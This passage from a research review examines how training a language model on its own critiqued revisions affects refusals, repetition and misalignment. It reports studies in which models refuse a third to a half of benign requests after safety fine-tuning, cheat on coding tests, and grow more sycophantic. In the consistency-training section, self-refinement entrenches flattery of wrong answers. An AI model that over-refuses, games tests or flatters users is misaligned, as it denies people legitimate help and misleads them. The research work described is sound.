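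The effect also depended on the kind of training that came next. With a different base model, training on documents raised charter-following by 34 points when followed by training on supervised examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without reasoning. The task is artificial and the documents are not revised answers, but the result is a reason to test a trained model's decisions as well as its stated values.

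Training on harmless data can have a similar effect. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training two released versions of Qwen3-32B, one that had only supervised alignment training and one that was also trained on documents first. They used benign data containing the model's own reasoning. Misalignment rose back towards its original level in both, but more slowly in the model trained on documents. Scores on a science test recovered at the same time. They ran each only once, but the result suggests that developers should repeat alignment tests after every later stage of training.

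### Refusals, jailbreaks and general ability in newer models

Few recent projects measure a model right after it trains on revisions, though SIGMA does so for its revision baseline. *Constitution or Collapse?* evaluates its Llama 3 model only after preference training, as does *Beyond Preferences* with its Mistral models. Other studies of supervised safety training use answers other than revisions, but they show how this stage can affect a model.

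The clearest risk is over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models of 8 and 3 billion parameters on adversarial prompts with no benign ones mixed in. It used different methods to choose the training prompts.

| Measure | 8B, before | 8B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded (WildJailbreak) | 11.5% | 2.1–3.1% | 20.1% | 0.9–1.1% |
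| Benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, refused | 20–22% | 74–84% | 14–22% | 90–94% |
| Plain benign prompts, refused | 4.5% | 32–36% | 5.1% | 44–55% |

The training made the models better at resisting jailbreaks, but it also made them refuse about a third to a half of ordinary requests. This supports the 2022 decision to mix helpful answers with the revisions. However, those answers were to ordinary requests, so they may not be enough to teach a model how to handle benign requests that look dangerous.

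A model can learn how to refuse before it learns which prompts to refuse. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, supervised training made refusals more fluent, but one model then refused 40.5% of benign prompts and answered only 18% helpfully. Adding DPO lowered false refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

Over-refusal doesn't always follow from supervised training, and preference training doesn't always reduce it. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) used supervised training to teach a Qwen model to draft an answer and check its safety before replying, much like a critique-and-revision loop run at inference time. The model handled 95% of benign test prompts correctly, compared with 77% for a model trained with DPO, and it resisted jailbreaks better on average. Checking what the drafted answer would reveal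 probably helps, since a frightening question can have a harmless answer.

The amount and method of training also matter. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models on answers they had written using their own safety guidelines, then tested them without the guidelines. More supervised training made the models safer at first but eventually raised over-refusal, mainly on benign prompts designed to resemble jailbreaks. The paper also tested an attack that searches for wording to defeat a particular model. Supervised training lowered the attack's success rate by 26 points on a 14-billion-parameter model, while DPO lowered it by 3. On an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered it more than supervised training did.

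*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that extra compute did not improve the balance between safety and refusal in its supervised models. The learning rate had more effect than compute or the choice of examples.

Fine-tuning often lowers general ability too. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared several safety datasets for reasoning models and found that supervised training frequently lowered scores in science and competition mathematics. Only STAR-1 made models consistently safer across types of harm, while the other datasets brought small gains or made some results worse. In the same study, reinforcement learning struck a better balance between safety and reasoning. Some of the damage may be temporary. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, science and instruction-following scores fell after the document stage but had nearly recovered by the end of reinforcement learning, which included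 mathematics and coding problems.

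## What goes wrong when a model trains on its own revisions

Because supervised fine-tuning copies everything in the revisions, the new model also learns any repeated emojis, uncorrected falsehoods and overused phrases they contain.

### Repeated endings in a small model

*Constitution or Collapse?* replicates both stages of Constitutional AI with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Xue Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, first fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The model then answered about 11,000 harmful questions and revised each answer once. Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the revisions. In the second stage, Zhang used DPO to train it on about 5,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-4o choosing the less harmful answer in each pair.

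The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Each MT-Bench item has a question and a follow-up. Most of the loss came from the follow-ups, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28, while the score for first answers dropped only from 6.84 to 6.63. Zhang suggests that the model lost points by declining toxic questions, but most MT-Bench questions are about ordinary subjects such as writing and mathematics.

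A more likely cause is repetition, which Zhang noticed when reading the outputs. The final model would finish an answer, offer further help, wish the user a great day, and then repeat the whole sequence. Zhang attributed this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. The model had apparently learned to repeat its endings in general. A first answer that ends in a loop also stays in the conversation when the follow-up arrives, which could explain why the second score fell so much further. The diagnosis is plausible but untested, because Zhang didn't train a model without the emojis.

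Once a model starts repeating itself, it has trouble stopping. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters continued another model's answers from a point 200 tokens after they had started repeating. The Qwen model kept the repetition going in 93% of cases. If the chance of one more repeat is always $r$, the average number of further repeats is $r/(1-r)$. That is 1 when $r$ is 50%, 19 when it is 95% and 99 when it is 99%, so a small increase in $r$ can add many repeats when $r$ is already high.

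Zhang calls the result *model collapse*, which usually means damage that builds up over several generations of models trained on generated data. Here the damage appeared after one set of revisions and one round of preference training. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but results from one model of one size are weak evidence for that.

### Cleaning the revisions

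The obvious remedy is to clean the revisions before training on them. *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a 2026 course project by Zhang, used GPT-4o-mini to remove repeated sentences, surplus sign-offs, emojis, stray non-English characters and unfinished final sentences. Zhang instructed the model to add nothing and to leave each answer's degree of compliance or refusal unchanged. This rule is sensible because a cleaner that softened refusals would undo the behaviour that the revisions were meant to teach.

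Zhang cleaned the revisions, then cleaned the pairs of answers that the fine-tuned model wrote for DPO. Without the second cleaning, any repetitive loops the model still produced could have entered the preference data.

The supervised loss fell from 2.06 to 1.73, and during DPO the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%. Zhang describes both stages as free of collapse, but these figures don't establish that. The training loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a finished, well-formed answer, whereas loops appear when the model continues its own text. Zhang also didn't train a model on uncleaned data in the same setup. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition but reports no results.

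The repetition test is simple enough to use on any set of revisions. It counts sequences of $n$ words in an answer and calculates

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different sequences}}{\text{total number of sequences}}.$$

If an answer consists of "Have a great day!" three times, it has 11 two-word sequences, of which only 4 are different. Its rep-2, the share of two-word sequences that repeat earlier ones, is therefore 64%. A developer can set aside revisions with high rep-2 before training and then measure rep-2 in the finished model's answers.

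### Models trained to misbehave

A bad habit is hard to deal with when a model repeats it in its revisions and then trains on them. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They studied *consistency training*, a class of methods that train a model to agree with itself across samples, prompts or versions of an answer. They count the self-critique and revision of Constitutional AI as one such method.

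They began by giving open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking.* The model learned to cheat on tasks, for example by writing code that contains the expected test results.
- *Emergent misalignment.* The model trained on subtly risky financial advice, which can lead to bad behaviour on unrelated questions.
- *Sycophancy.* The model saw about 20 conversations in which a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant agreed. The test used wrong answers, such as a user who thinks that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.
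- *Spurious correlation.* The model learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.

The method closest to the revision loop was *self-refinement*. The faulty model drafted an answer to a new prompt, then received the draft with the instruction "Please carefully review the draft answer above and provide an improved, final version." The researchers fine-tuned the same model on the final versions. As a control, they tried plain self-training, which used the model's unrevised first answers. The table shows the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

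| Fault | Rate before | Change after plain self-training | Change after self-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −7.1 | −11.6 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −0.8 | −5.3 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +1.2 | +0.1 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | −0.7 | +7.8 |

Self-refinement made the models cheat less but also made them more sycophantic, in that they agreed more with wrong answers. Plain self-training also reduced cheating, so some of that improvement came from training on the model's own text rather than from revising it. Self-training did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that the refinement step caused the increase.

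The evidence for that cause is suggestive at best. Results varied widely between runs, so the 7.8-point rise has a standard error of about 3.4 points even if the roughly 25 runs are treated as independent. The runs came from only five models, so the real uncertainty is larger. On matching runs, the difference in sycophancy between self-refinement and plain self-training was not statistically significant.

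The paper's main text reports a smaller fall in reward hacking, 9.9 points. That average covers 27 runs and apparently adds one run on each of two 70-billion-parameter models. Reward hacking must have risen by about 11 points on average in those two runs to account for the difference. In a separate result on the same two models, reward hacking also rose in all ten runs across five methods, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat in a more coherent way that survives the process. They treat the result as exploratory because they trained each large model with only one random seed.

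### Why agreement survives

The researchers think this happens because some faults are brittle and others are stable. There are many ways to cheat, and the cheating (reward-hacking) answers varied widely, whereas sycophantic answers followed one template of validation and praise. When the researchers compared answers from an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model to the same prompts, the KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. A second attempt may therefore drop a cheating trick but is likely to repeat flattery. Asking for an "improved" version may even encourage the model to add more praise.

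Earlier training made a large difference. Averaged over five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. This is reassuring for the critique-and-revision loop, where an instruction-tuned or helpful-only model usually writes the revisions. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the protection may depend on how a developer did the earlier training.

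Consistency training also affected behaviour the researchers had not targeted. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix describes this as a safety improvement, but the main text treats a higher score as more harmful, which is how the test is normally scored.

### What a principle would change

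The instruction in the refinement prompt was to improve the draft, with no principle defining an improvement. The model therefore had to rely on its own standard for a good answer, which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Because the experiment tested unguided revision, its results may not apply to a loop with a constitution.

A relevant principle could make a large difference. Suppose the instruction had been to work out the answer independently and correct the user if necessary. The faulty model can presumably still calculate a greatest common divisor, since the conversations it learned from include the working. For 48 and 18 it would get 6, which would plainly contradict the draft's agreement with 8. The 2022 loop similarly used principles that opposed the helpful-only model's tendency to comply. *RefineBench* also found that models could fix far more of their mistakes when given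 a list of what to look for.

A critique principle that doesn't address sycophancy would probably do little to reduce it. None of the 16 principles in "Constitutional AI" (2022) deals with agreeing to false claims. Asking a model to remove anything harmful from a sycophantic draft about arithmetic gives it little more guidance than asking for a better version. The principle that calls for the tone of a caring friend might make the flattery worse.

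Even a relevant principle may fail if the fault also affects how the model applies it. A model that agrees with whatever it reads could approve its own draft. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but researchers could do so by repeating the self-refinement runs with three instructions: the original one, one with a principle about harm, and one with a principle about correcting users. With 25 runs for each instruction, they could detect differences of about 10 points if results varied between runs as much as before.

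### How a critic's habits reach the student

A revision can fix the fault and still teach something unwanted. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with text-to-image models. When an image doesn't match the user's prompt, a second model, the critic, writes a fuller prompt. The image model then learns to produce from the user's prompt what it would have produced from the critic's. This is context distillation, with the critic's prompt as the context.

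In one example, a user asks for four brown monkeys and gets three. The critic's prompt restores the number but also puts the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. The critic typically expanded a 10-word prompt to between 22 and 25 words. In 59% to 74% of revisions, it added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested.

To measure how much of this the image model would learn, the researchers told the critic to include a warm sunset in every revised scene. The table shows results for one image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after training with the ordinary critic (first column) and with the sunset critic (second column).

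| Training method | Score for matching the prompt | Images with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| Imitate the result of the critic's prompt | 21.4 | 82.1% |
| Contrast the critic's prompt with the user's prompt, edited to describe the faulty image | 25.4 | 81.9% |
| Contrast two versions of the critic's prompt | 25.4 | 2.2% |

Imitating the critic's prompt taught the model a great deal about sunsets and very little about following instructions. To see why, let $c$ be the user's prompt for four monkeys and $r$ the critic's longer prompt. Let $h$ be the user's prompt with "three" in place of "four", which describes the faulty image, and let $\tilde r$ be the critic's prompt with the same substitution. If $v(p)$ is the model's prediction for prompt $p$, the change that training asks for is

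$$v(r) - v(c) = \big[v(r)-v(\tilde r)\big] - \big[v(c)-v(h)\big] + \big[v(\tilde r)-v(h)\big].$$

The first two brackets both measure the change from three monkeys to four, one in the critic's words and the other in the user's, but with opposite signs, so they largely cancel. The last bracket compares two descriptions of the same faulty image, so it contains only the critic's additions, and it makes up most of what is left. At the stage of image generation that determines the layout, only 5.7% of the energy of the requested change pointed towards the correction.

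Contrasting $r$ with $h$ restores the correction but also keeps everything the critic added. The last method contrasts $r$ with $\tilde r$, which differs from $r$ only in the number, so the critic's additions (the mossy log and the sunset) cancel out.

Limiting the critic to shorter revisions did not solve the problem. When the model imitated those revisions, sunsets still appeared in 75.5% of images. Changing only the faulty word teaches the model nothing, because the user's prompt already says "four" and the revision leaves it unchanged.

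Habits also appeared without any instruction to the critic. In one run that contrasted $r$ with $h$, the ordinary critic mentioned warm light in 4.5% of its revisions, and 25.9% of the trained model's images had a sunset. Random mistakes did little damage. When Li and colleagues replaced a quarter of the critiques with critiques of other images, the score for their full method fell only from 30.9 to 30.4, and replacing half lowered it to 28.4. Random errors vary in direction and partly average out, but a habit biases the data the same way every time. This may be one reason the 2022 loop worked despite many inaccurate critiques.

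### The same problem in text

Unlike the image experiment, which put the correction in the prompt, a critique-and-revision loop for text puts it in the answer. This helps the developer because a revision that changes one sentence of a draft is a useful training example, so the reviser doesn't have to rewrite everything. If the reviser rewrites everything anyway, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole rewrite, and the loss doesn't separate the correction from the style.

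Several results suggest that style spreads easily in text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, including a teacher that answered in Spanish. The student picked up the Spanish in every setup except training with reverse KL on its own text. Supervised fine-tuning on revisions uses forward KL on text from another source, so it lacks both protections.

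OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, describes a case in a deployed product. A reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers with metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. The habit then spread to other modes. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's outputs became supervised training data, which made the model still more likely to use such metaphors. The company withdrew the personality and removed the faulty reward. The habit began with reinforcement learning, not revision, but training on a reviser's outputs could spread phrases it overuses in the same way.

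Style can also crowd out what the training is for. Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, trained a small Qwen model to imitate a copy of itself that could see the solution to each mathematics problem. The student's answers became shorter and more confident, and its accuracy on new problems stayed about the same. The researchers then added a second copy that saw a wrong solution, and rewarded each token $y_t$ according to

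$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p_+(y_t)}{p_-(y_t)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its probabilities with the right and wrong solutions in view. Both copies were more confident than the student, so that shared tendency largely cancelled, and accuracy on new problems improved. This is the text counterpart of filling one description with "four" and then with "three".

A developer could build closely matched pairs by having a model put the original fault back into the revised answer and using the result as the rejected answer in DPO. Using the draft as the rejected answer is simpler, but it also rewards every difference in style between draft and revision. Closely matched pairs can cause likelihood displacement, which CH-Wang and colleagues encountered with small edits, so the developer would need a loss designed for such pairs.

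For plain supervised training, it is easier to control how the reviser writes. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the model that writes corrections three samples of the student's writing. The correcting model is instructed to match the student's tone, length and level of detail without letting the samples influence the decision. The samples leave out the student's actions because those are decisions, not style. The same prompt would work in a revision loop, with samples from the model the developer is about to train.

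Specific feedback helps for a similar reason. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a model learning to solve problems scored 5.3 points higher when trained with a critique that followed its own steps than with a complete reference solution. The reference solution used different wording and a different approach, so it pushed the model to change even the steps it had got right.

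### Which faults a model can find in its own work

Some mistakes survive because the model doesn't check for them, although it would correct them in someone else's text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own answer, and models often corrected only the user's. This gap, called the self-correction blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%.

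These models could evidently correct the errors, and a single word was enough to make them do it. A critique request should have much the same effect, since it also interrupts the answer and calls for a check. Giving the draft to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work goes further, because the copy then treats any error as coming from outside.

Critique and revision don't correct a false claim that the model treats as true. The model will write the claim in the draft and approve it in the critique, and a fresh copy of the model will do the same. Tests with planted errors can hide this problem. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain a factual mistake, and that the critic catches 90% of planted mistakes but only 40% of the model's own. If every detected mistake gets fixed, a developer relying on the planted test would expect 1% of revisions to still be wrong, but 6% would be. Developers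 should therefore measure the critic on the model's own mistakes, which people or a reliable external source must first identify.

A critique of a single answer can't catch a model's habits, because one mention of a goblin, one sunset or one friendly closing line is harmless. Habits show up only across many answers, so an easy way to find them is to count phrases in the drafts and revisions. If a phrase appears in 100 of 10,000 drafts and 300 of 10,000 revisions, the reviser is adding it. The developer should repeat the count on the trained model's answers, because training can make a habit more common than it was in the data.

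Using a different model as judge is not always enough. Africa and Mani had an independent reward model choose the best of several answers from each faulty model, and sycophancy still rose in 18 of 20 runs, although only by 1.5 points on average. In another test, replacing half of the training answers with answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama almost eliminated the fall in reward hacking. The exact sizes of the falls are doubtful, because the appendix reports drops of up to 39 points from a starting rate of 23%. Still, neither result supports the assumption that a stronger or independent model will catch whatever the first one missed.

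Arithmetic has a better check, since a few lines of code can calculate a greatest common divisor and show whether the user was right. Where no such check exists, Africa and Mani offer a way to test a judge before relying on it. Let $S$ be the judge's score for an answer, and let $M$ be 1 if the answer has the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The quantity to measure is

$$\eta(s) = P(M = 1 \mid S = s),$$

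the share of answers with score $s$ that have the fault. The best of several answers tends to have a higher score than a random one. If $\eta$ rises with the score, choosing the best answer therefore selects for the fault, and choosing from more answers makes this worse. If $\eta$ falls, selection helps. In most of the researchers' own tests, the curve was nearly flat, so the judge's choices made little difference either way. Drawing the curve takes a sample of answers that people have marked for the fault, and a developer can do it before the judge selects any training data.
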